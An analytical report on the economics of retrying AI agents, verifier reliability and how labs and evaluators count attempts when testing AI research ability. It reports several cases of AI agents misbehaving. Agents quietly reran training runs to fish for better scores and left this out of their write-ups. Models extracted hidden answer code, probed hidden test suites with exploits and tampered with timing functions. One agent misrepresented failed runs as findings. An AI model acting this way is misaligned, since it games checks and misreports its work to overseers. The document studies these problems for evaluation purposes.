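How much retries help then depends on how closely results at the two scales correlate. Suppose the gains from many ideas follow a normal distribution at each scale, with a correlation of ρ between them. The best of 20 ideas on small models will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average at that scale, but only 1.9ρ above average at full scale. If ρ is 0.3, the full-scale gain is about 0.6 standard deviations above average, and trying 1,000 ideas instead of 20 raises it only to about 1.0. If ρ is zero, choosing the idea that did best on small models is no better than choosing at random.

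Testing on larger models gives a better answer but takes far more compute. OpenRSI, a research community building a benchmark for AI research agents, has a pre-training task that uses 18,432 chip-hours on H100s, a common AI chip, for each run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 18 hours for one run and more than two weeks for 20. The models in this task have at most about 2.5 billion parameters, which is still small. A lab can test an idea at several increasing sizes and drop it as soon as the gain starts to shrink, but the last and most informative tests will always be the hardest to repeat because they use the most compute.

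### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole project of this sort. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method, a way to improve a model after its main training. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

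On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from steps the rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method was essentially useless.

Both agents then reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. An evaluator who looked only at the best score would have recorded progress. As with the noisy script timings, repeating the winning run would expose the error, but someone has to know to repeat it.

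Having the idea was only part of the difficulty, since newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training didn't fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial, unacknowledged reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several negative experiments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because research teams tried many ideas and Epoch chose SDPO, one that had worked well enough to publish. Most human teams given one comparable project would presumably also fall short of SDPO. A fairer test would compare a batch of agent projects with a batch of human ones, including the failures. The misleading write-ups would still be a problem, because people would have to check every result.

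### Questions of judgement

Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade whole papers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

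They rejected both, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. This surprised the study's collaborators, as nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed mostly because they committed to a direction too early. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious within ten hours after small, unconvincing tests. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a direction after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's scaffold, failed in much the same ways.

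More attempts might help with this failure. A lab could launch 20 agents, assign each a different hypothesis, and forbid them to abandon it in the first two days. The lab would then have 20 papers to judge, and an expert took days to judge just one.

AI reviewers could not reliably take over that job. The agents used one throughout, and it never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but also so many minor ones that the agents did not act on the serious ones. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

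Human peer review is also less reliable than it looks. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Because generating papers is cheap, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. *The AI Scientist-v2* reports that one of three papers its developers submitted to a workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. Disclosing the other two makes the result much more informative.

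The same weakness shows up in smaller decisions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on Epoch's own office work. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. No program crashed, and no test suite would have caught the mistake. Epoch found in November that a model preferred its own output to better human work, and such a model is unlikely to catch the mistake either. In the office tests, models generally did better on defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

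The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected roughly this division, thinking AI would automate engineering more easily than generating ideas. People disagree about how much the harder-to-automate work matters. *AI R&D Automation* argues that AI research is 99% perspiration, such as scaling up data, fixing breakages and sweeping through settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt, and that Anthropic puts people's share of directional decisions in the single digits.

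Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended. Counting decisions is a poor way to find out. If people make only five of the 100 choices in a lab's project, those five may well include what to study and when to stop, and a mistake in either can waste the rest of the work.

### Reward hacking as a failure of the verifier

When an agent games a test, the lab's practical problem is that its verifier accepts the result. More capable agents may find more ways to get such results accepted.

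When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in a hidden test suite. Keeping tests secret is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if an agent's code runs alongside them.

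Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

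METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

With a model like this, an evaluator who reports pass@20 with an unguarded verifier may be measuring how often the model can exploit the verifier. The problem persists in newer models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

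Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two projects. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. This may be because human experts would judge the paper and there was no fixed score to exploit. However, some collaborators thought that retreating so quickly to an easy negative result was similar to reward hacking.

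### Would a team accept code that passes its tests?

Test suites are the most common automatic check on software, but they can be wrong. In AISI's experiments, repeated submissions raised scores by 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of the gain from resubmitting may therefore come from models guessing what a faulty test required, though AISI's data don't show how much.

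Sound tests also miss much of what a team cares about. A reviewer will ask whether a change duplicates existing code, whether colleagues will understand it in a year, and whether it touches anything it shouldn't. An agent's code can pass the current tests and still make later changes harder. AI Research Brief's *Self-Distillation Strips Out Hesitation, OOD Drops 40%* (2026) summarises SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents extend their own code over several rounds. The agents' code was 2.2 times as redundant as that of human projects, none of the 11 models completed any task from beginning to end, and better prompts didn't fix the underlying problem.

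Side effects are another example. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI tested whether models could finish difficult tasks without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the changes alone, but only 0.44 for also completing the task correctly. A test suite that checked only whether the new feature worked would count some destructive attempts as successes.

Human acceptance rates can be far below what benchmark scores suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that reviewers judged Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, almost double the rate for Opus 4.8. Most of these projects are in fields such as design, architecture and video, so the figure can't be applied to research code, where tests catch more of the mistakes.

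### When review becomes the bottleneck

Agents can now produce code much faster than people can read it. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a task from MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming projects, that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR, which built the benchmark, estimate that the task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Reading all of that code before using it could easily take a team longer than the model took to write it.

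Suppose an engineer takes 30 hours to write some code and a colleague takes 10 hours to review it. If an agent writes the code instantly, the team still spends 10 hours reviewing it, so the team can get at most four times as much done, however many agents it runs. If the agent's code is unfamiliar or repetitive and takes 20 hours to review, that limit falls to twice as much.

Retries can even lower the limit if a team has to review every attempt, like the engineer who had to check all 20 training scripts. Automatic tests can remove the obvious failures first, and AI reviewers can remove more if the team knows their error rates. A team can also read only some of the code, such as the parts that handle data or security, and accept some risk in the rest.

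Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It dropped the task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Charts are also quick to check. Checking a new training method, and redoing it when an attempt fails, is still expensive.

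## When are retries cheap enough to replace a researcher?

An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one success, and the lab pays for every attempt and every check. If the verifier makes no mistakes, then:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $20, an automatic check costs $5, and 2% of attempts succeed. A successful result then costs $25 / 0.02 = $1,250 on average. An engineer who charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours for the same job costs $2,000, so the agent is cheaper despite its low success rate. If someone at the same hourly rate must instead spend half an hour checking each attempt, each check costs $50 and the average cost of a result rises to $3,500. The engineer is then cheaper, even though the agent's success rate hasn't changed.

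| Success rate | Cost per result with a $5 automatic check | Cost per result with a $50 check by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250 | $700 |
| 2% | $1,250 | $3,500 |
| 0.7% | $3,571 | $10,000 |
| 0.25% | $10,000 | $28,000 |

With the automatic check, the agent matches the engineer's price at a success rate of 1.25%. If a framework allowed agents to cost five times as much as people, the limit for this job would be $10,000, and a success rate of 0.25% would be enough. To confirm that an agent falls short of that rate, testers would need about 1,200 failures in a row by the 3/n rule, which would cost $30,000 for this one task.

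Anthropic's factor of 5 applies to its whole research staff, so we can't tell whether a model is within the limit from its cost on a single task. For example, a staff that does 100 jobs at $2,000 each costs $200,000. If agents do 95 of those jobs for $500 each and the other five for $100,000 each, the total is $547,500. That is 2.7 times the cost of the staff and within the limit, even though five of the jobs cost 50 times what a person would charge. But if agents can't do those five jobs at any price, the model does not fully substitute for the staff, even if it does the other 95 cheaply.

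The $1,250 is also only an average, and it assumes the lab runs one attempt at a time and stops at the first success. About one search in five would cost more than the engineer's $2,000. A lab in a hurry could run all its attempts at once, but it would need 149 of them, at a total cost of $3,725, for a 95% chance of at least one success. On average, three of those attempts would succeed, and the lab may need only one.

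### What imperfect checking adds

Suppose the $5 check accepts 95% of good work and 5% of bad work. The lab pays $25 / (0.02 × 0.95) = $1,316 per good result, only 5% more than with a perfect check. But it also accepts about 2.6 bad results for every good one. If each bad result costs $265 to discover and undo, the total reaches $2,000 per good result, and the agent is no longer cheaper than the researcher.

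A person can remove most of this damage cheaply by reviewing only the attempts that the automatic check accepts. It accepts 6.8% of attempts, so at $50 per review her time adds an average of $3.40 per attempt, and a good result costs $1,495. If she checked every attempt herself, a good result would cost $3,500.

Under Emadi's rule, a lab should buy another attempt if its expected net value is positive. To calculate this, the lab multiplies the value of a right result by the chance that the attempt produces one and the verifier accepts it, then subtracts the expected damage from a wrong acceptance and the cost of the attempt. If all attempts are alike, this value is the same each time, so the lab should either continue until the verifier accepts something or never start.

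A run of failures suggests that the task is harder than average. In the earlier example of a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate was 1%. After 30 failures on a task, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.25%, and after 100 failures it is 0.09%. At $25 an attempt, a success costs $2,500 at the initial rate and $27,500 at the rate after 100 failures. With the same agent, a lab that gives up early on tasks that keep failing can therefore get its results for much less than one that keeps retrying.

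### What a run costs

Even very long runs can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular ran its own tests alongside AISI's, with up to 1,000 turns per run. It paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, an agent that succeeded once in 50 runs would cost $500 per success, assuming it costs nothing to check whether each run succeeded.

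Irregular proposed the same measure without the checking and called it "cost per success". AISI and Irregular found that it falls at first as the budget per run grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a dead end. The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success may be well below the one that solves the most tasks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take about four times as many tokens with the larger budget. An evaluator looking for the limit of the model's ability should choose the larger budget, but a lab that only wants successes for as few tokens as possible might not.

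The price of an attempt can also be misleading in other ways. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove that it meets its specifications, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting spent the most in total but the least per completed repository, at $106 compared with $182 to $464 for the other configurations. Two of the weakest configurations were cheapest per specification met, at about 50 cents each, because they met the easy specifications and then stopped making progress. A lab that needs complete, working software would overpay if it chose its agent by lowest total cost or lowest cost per specification.

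Failed runs also tended to cost more than successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the median was $15 for an unfinished run and $9 for a complete solution. Some of these costs are estimates, because the time limit ended 223 runs before they recorded their usage. A lab that estimated its total cost from successful runs alone would guess too low, and at a 2% success rate nearly all of the money goes to failed runs.

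### 300 attempts at a kernel

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives an unusually complete example of cheap retries in AI research. Kernels are small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a chip, and faster ones save money every time the network runs. With most models, METR's agent made 300 attempts at each problem, eight at a time. Each attempt started from the original code or an earlier attempt, with faster code more likely to be chosen, so the attempts were not independent.

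METR spent up to $35 per agent on each problem, compared with about $1 in the original version of the benchmark. The best of the original attempts made the code 1.05 times as fast on average. METR's agent made it 1.81 times as fast with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.01 times as fast when METR took the best result from any model. Performance was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts.

Optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise have run for more than 27 hours on an H100. The optimised program ran 1.81 times as fast, which cuts 27 hours to about 15, so the optimisation cost roughly as much as 12 hours of chip time. Human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel. If an engineer charged 100 times as much as the agent for the same speed-up, the break-even point would be 2,700 hours. METR notes that the agent could serve small projects that would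 never have hired an engineer, where retries are clearly worth paying for but don't replace anyone.

METR was careful not to conclude that its agent could automate kernel engineering. The starting code was simple and unoptimised, and nobody gave human engineers the same problems. METR estimates that a leading lab spends about five engineer-years making each new model design run efficiently, around 100,000 times the resources the agent used. The agent's kernels never matched the best human ones in originality or sophistication, and the agent failed when METR asked it to adapt one of those, FlashAttention 2, to new constraints. The low cost of each result on ordinary kernels is therefore weak evidence about how much difficult ones would cost.

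The whole project also took about four engineer-weeks. At $100 an hour, that is $16,000, or about $73 for each of the roughly 220 problems, twice what an agent spent on one. A company would easily recover this cost over thousands of kernels, but not over ten. The cost of building an automatic verifier also has to be spread over enough results. If the verifier costs $30,000 and reduces the cost of a result from $3,500 to $1,250, it pays for itself on the fourteenth result.

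### Agents and wages

On routine tasks, agents are far cheaper than people before counting failures. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that, across several occupations, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 with GPT-4o. If checking were free and perfect, retrying the Claude agent until it succeeded would match the human price at a success rate of about 10%, or about 30% if each check cost $5.

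*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but only a quarter of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. At $100 an hour, a person doing a three-hour task costs $300. With a 46% success rate, an agent is cheaper if an attempt and its check together cost less than $138, and the fivefold limit allows up to $690. This assumes that every task has the same 46% chance of success.

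Udinmwen also reports that top researchers run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. That is 29 times the daily cost of the engineer in the example, not counting the researcher's own pay. The figure is a maximum, and the agents may do the work of many engineers. But it suggests that a company in a race will pay much more than a person's wage to get results sooner, so it might keep paying for agents above a framework's cost limit.

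### Costs that token prices miss

An agent that invents training methods has to test them, and the chips for those tests can cost far more than its tokens. Suppose each attempt in the original example also needs 200 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour. An attempt and its check now cost $525, so at a 2% success rate a result costs $26,250. If the engineer needs three of these experiments, her result costs $3,500, and the agent is 7.5 times as expensive. To cost no more than five times as much, it would need a success rate of 3%, 12 times the rate that was enough when experiments were free. Halving the price of tokens would reduce the agent's cost by only 2%.

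Large experiments make this worse. At the same price, one run of the OpenRSI pre-training task would cost about $46,000, and 50 runs $2.3 million. A lab can't always rent more chips at the going rate, so it may have to postpone other research to make room for those runs. When experiments are expensive, an agent with a low success rate is therefore a poor substitute for a researcher who chooses her experiments well. At the other extreme, running kernels made up only 2.5% of the cost of METR's agent with o1 and 27% with GPT-4o.

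It is unclear how much experiments limit research at the leading labs today. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. That is evidence against a hard limit on the company's research as a whole, but only weak evidence about whether Anthropic could run 50 attempts at each large experiment, because its staff presumably screen out most ideas before that stage.

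Retries also take time. If an attempt takes 12 hours, 50 attempts in sequence take 25 days. Running them in parallel takes half a day but needs 50 times the hardware, and the lab loses the savings from stopping once an attempt succeeds.

Staff time is harder to reduce by buying more hardware. At $100 an hour, the 4.4 hours that people with Fable 5 needed in METR's fine-tuning pilot would cost $440, and cheaper tokens would not lower that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a possible "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than their speed at checking, so checking gets more expensive even as each check takes less time. It predicts that companies will be tempted to deploy agents without the oversight they can no longer afford. Checking is especially expensive when the outcome takes years to appear, as it can for a research direction but not for a kernel,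 because the expert remains responsible throughout.

Cutting back on checks would also make the agent look cheaper than it is. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) warns that a cost per solved task is only as reliable as the verification used. In one case, a summary measure showed a few percent distortion in a simulated circuit, while the full recording showed about 41%. In another, an agent read old answers even though its prompt told it not to, and the researchers had to block this in the software. Accepting such runs would have raised the number of solved tasks and lowered the apparent cost per task. The paper recommends reporting the cost with the success rate, the cost of failures, the token budget and the treatment of invalid runs.

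### Many short attempts or one long one

A lab can also spend its money on fewer, longer attempts. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, show how to choose if the aim is at least one success within a fixed, fairly large budget. For an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best option is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

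The option with the lowest cost per accepted result can differ from the one most likely to produce a result on a fixed budget. Suppose a lab can buy short attempts for $25 each with a 2% success rate, or long ones for $1,300 each with a 90% success rate, including the cost of checking. The short attempts are cheaper per accepted result, at $1,250 compared with $1,444. But with $3,900 to spend, the lab could buy 156 short attempts and have a 96% chance of at least one success, or three long ones and have a 99.9% chance. The short attempts are better for a lab that needs many results and can use every success, while the long ones are better for a lab that needs one particular result and has to commit the money in advance.

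Dong and Shigida compared repeated single answers with agents that could run and debug their code on 216 competitive programming problems, spending up to $2 per problem. Repeated single answers solved more problems for the same money than either one agent or three agents with a third of the budget each. The agents sometimes cycled through small variations of a wrong idea. An agent's ability to explore files and run tests is less useful here than in most research because these problems are short and self-contained. But on advanced mathematics, three of the newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

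Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested agents on 12 automatically scored tasks much closer to AI research, including kernels, load balancing and formal proofs. Returns from independent attempts soon diminished, and 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100. On one machine learning task, doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working six hours each did better, and better still if they could share notes.

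Splitting the agents into several small teams worked best. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working separately. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested the single team. Agents in a team build on each other's discoveries, and ten teams still give the lab ten chances to get lucky. METR's kernel agent also built on earlier work, which may explain why it was still improving after 200 attempts.

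Using teams also changes which model is the better value. A team of ten agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When the budget was the price of five Sol agents, the small model's teams scored higher than Sol on four of eight tasks. A lab that tested the small model with single attempts would badly underestimate what the model could do for the money.

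### When prices fall

An agent with a success rate of 0.2% costs $12,500 per result in the original example, more than five times the engineer's $2,000. If the price of an attempt drops from $20 to $10, a result costs $7,500 and the agent is within the limit, even though the model's weights, success rate and test scores haven't changed.

Such reductions are common, and some don't affect a model's output at all. In exact speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and the large model checks it, so that the output has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Better memory management can also let the same chips serve more requests. Emadi points out that improvements like these allow more attempts for the same money, even if each attempt is no better than before. A newer model may also be cheaper to run. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of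 six benchmarks, later models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. But a company would normally test a new model before relying on it, and may not plan to retest an old one just because its price fell.

The cost of checking limits how much cheaper attempts can reduce the cost of a result. Even if attempts were free, having a person check each one for $50 would bring the cost per successful result to $25,000 for an agent with a 0.2% success rate. To stay within $10,000, the agent would have to succeed at least 0.5% of the time, or 0.05% with the $5 automatic check. Cheap tokens are therefore most likely to move a model over a cost-based threshold in research that a computer can score.

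The cost of retries should be measured by what the developer pays. A developer running its own model pays for chips and electricity, which may cost much less than the list price that outside testers pay. But when chips are scarce, the developer could have sold the tokens it uses, so its true cost is closer to the list price.

A model can also cross the threshold because human labor becomes more expensive. If the engineer's job came to cost $3,000 instead of $2,000, the fivefold limit would rise to $15,000, and the agent would qualify at its current cost of $12,500. A month later, a chip shortage could raise the agent's cost above the limit again. It would be odd to relax security every time chip prices rose, so a company with a cost-based threshold probably has to treat a crossing as permanent or assess its models at the prices it expects over the next year or two.

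## How have labs and evaluators disputed elicitation?

When testing a model's ability to do AI research, Anthropic usually reports the best of many attempts, while OpenAI usually reports the average. Outsiders have seldom challenged either choice, and have argued more about scaffolds, how much time and access testers get, and what a company can conclude from asking its own staff.

### One success in ten

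Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical threshold. It required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, defined as a 50% "aggregate success rate" on tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. The policy listed five tasks as placeholders, and Anthropic planned to design better ones with advice from ARC Evals, now called METR.

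That definition left open how to count repeated attempts. Anthropic settled this when it tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the five tasks, meaning at least three. The rule appears in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a LessWrong forum post.

This was a low bar, which makes sense for a test meant to give early warning. A model could pass with three successes in 50 attempts, an average of 6%. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt on every task would pass the test about 32% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would pass about 77% of the time.

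The dispute was over what Anthropic would have to do if a model passed. Anthropic called the passing score a "yellow line", above which it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. The post's author had read the 2023 policy as making 50% the threshold itself, so that any model that passed would need the stronger safeguards without further judgement by the company. An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in terminology. Another commenter compared the documents and concluded that the 50% applied to a whole class of tasks, of which the five were only examples. The author then withdrew the accusation. Claude 3 Opus had not reached the line, so the answer made no practical difference at the time.

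The same employee also conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation", although Anthropic had publicly called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. He said the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken them across. Making ten attempts per task doesn't fix under-elicitation, because all ten share the same poor prompt or missing tool.

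In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the numerical threshold with a description of a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A critic at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, objected that without numbers Anthropic could redefine the threshold as its models improved. The post's author agreed that the new policy was vaguer but pointed out that the old one was not precise either. Both are right. Replacing a researcher is much closer to the danger than passing three tasks out of five, but nobody can tell from the new wording whether one success in ten attempts would count.

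The US and British governments' AI institutes also counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in any of several attempts when they jointly tested new models in late 2024. The British institute, AISI, now often reports the number of successes as well. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A rule that required only one success would have scored the two models the same, but readers who have the counts can apply a different rule.

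### Fifteen days with o3

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), METR had tested early versions over 15 days and seen some of OpenAI's results. METR estimated time horizons, at a 50% success rate, of about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini, which was better than it had expected from earlier trends.

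Some readers asked whether the comparison with older models was fair. METR had let o3 and o4-mini use up to 16 million tokens per task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. If the lower limit had cut Claude's attempts short, part of the apparent progress would have come from the larger budget. A METR employee replied that METR had chosen 2 million because it seemed high enough not to limit agents. Earlier agents had stopped improving well before then, so he didn't expect a larger budget to help much. He added that the choice might be out of date and that a colleague was checking. His answer was plausible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would soon have been wrong for newer models. A year later, AISI found hacking tasks that models solved only with at least 10 million tokens.

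Small samples were another concern, particularly on RE-Bench. On one task, which asks the agent to speed up a kernel, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 42%. Across all tasks, METR detected reward hacking in only about 1% of attempts.

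METR's usual rule of scoring hacks as zero mattered much more on this task than you would expect from the overall rate of 1%. At this task's rate of 5 in 24, a batch of eight runs has an 85% chance of including at least one tampered run. An evaluator who kept the best score from each batch without checking for tampering would mostly record hacks.

METR's broader complaint was about access. It concluded that o3 did not pose a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance. It suggested that outsiders also test models during development, test for sandbagging and allow for known gaps in elicitation. More attempts would not have resolved this complaint, because even a thousand runs of o3 in METR's own scaffold would not have shown what OpenAI might achieve by training the model further on similar tasks.

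Apollo Research, another outside tester, studies deception by AI models. It tested how well the models could sabotage other AI systems when told to. Apollo planned to report the highest score from up to five runs, but for practical reasons it ran some models fewer times on some tests, in some cases only once. It therefore called its results a conservative lower bound. The results are also hard to compare across models, because a model with a 20% chance of success per run has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

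### Why OpenAI averages its attempts

In the o3 card, OpenAI explained why it prefers to score single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI ran o3 four times on each task and averaged the results to estimate pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. It chose this measure because a real engineer also has to write a fix without knowing which tests it must pass. For its coding interview questions, by contrast, OpenAI treated the tests as part of the problem.

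This argument is reasonable against pass@k, which would credit o3 for a fix that only the hidden tests could identify. It is weaker against best-of-*n*, because a lab can choose among several fixes without seeing the hidden tests. In the software repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, language models acting as judges kept 78% of the gain from eight attempts, a gain that a pass@1 score leaves out.

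OpenAI's older method also allowed a few retries under the name pass@1. Models before o3-mini got five tries at each bug, and OpenAI averaged only the tries that produced some change to the code. A model that made no change to the code four times and a correct fix once would score 100% on that bug, while a model that produced four wrong fixes and one correct one would score 20%, although both succeeded once in five tries. OpenAI averaged all the tries for o3, which removes this discrepancy.

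OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) uses several rules for counting attempts in its tests of hacking and self-improvement. For professional-level hacking contests, OpenAI made 16 runs and reported pass@12. For simulated attacks on whole networks, one success in 16 runs counted as a pass, and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of 15 scenarios. But OpenAI scored single attempts on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

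The older GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score on those 20 problems, 8.33%. Each problem is worth 5%, so the figure must be an average over several attempts. A pass@12 score could have been anywhere from about 8% to 65%, depending on how the successes were spread across problems. Knowing the actual pass@12 score would help readers judge whether OpenAI's staff could have got useful help from the model by running it 12 times.

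OpenAI gave a reason for using pass@1 on one hacking test, CVE-Bench, in which models look for known types of flaws in web applications. Its experts consider these flaws fairly easy to find, so it wanted to know whether the model could find them consistently. Consistency makes an attack cheaper, and an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. Cost also matters in AI research, but detection does not, since a company running experiments on its own computers has no need to avoid it.

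The one-in-16 rule has a weakness too, because luck can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it. If both had a 5% chance of success per run, each would pass the scenario 56% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of a difference in ability. An average over the 16 runs would have been nearly as uncertain for such rare successes, but readers could have seen that the models differed by one or two runs.

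OpenAI concluded in March that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement. By July it had dropped two of the three tests behind that judgement. Its test on internal coding tasks was becoming saturated, and some of the OpenAI-Proof problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. Low scores on OpenAI-Proof were therefore partly due to flaws in the test, and no number of attempts would have solved the impossible problems. The conclusion may still have been correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than it had seemed.

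The replacement tests, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, are closer to real AI research. They include 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken researchers hours to days to fix, and tasks on writing kernels and training small models. OpenAI now plots scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does, instead of giving one number. The plots show what longer attempts achieve but not what separate retries would add. On a task about improving a partly trained model, however, high-effort runs sometimes focused too narrowly on the evaluation and did worse. OpenAI had also cut the time limit on that task from ten hours to five.

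By OpenAI's own reasoning, several of these tasks suit retries. In the kernel task, the agent receives the tests for speed and correctness, so anyone running 20 copies could use the same tests to pick the best result. The training task measures how quickly a script reaches a target score, which is also easy to compare across runs.

OpenAI comes closest to testing this in its revised version of MLE-bench, which has 72 machine learning competitions. An agent may submit up to three entries to a leaderboard and see how each one scores. OpenAI first produced strong solutions with a scaffold that uses extra computing, then ranked other solutions, made without the scaffold, against these. OpenAI therefore used the better results as a grading standard instead of counting them as the model's own. For a threshold on what a company could automate, the scores with the scaffold would be at least as relevant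 as those without it.

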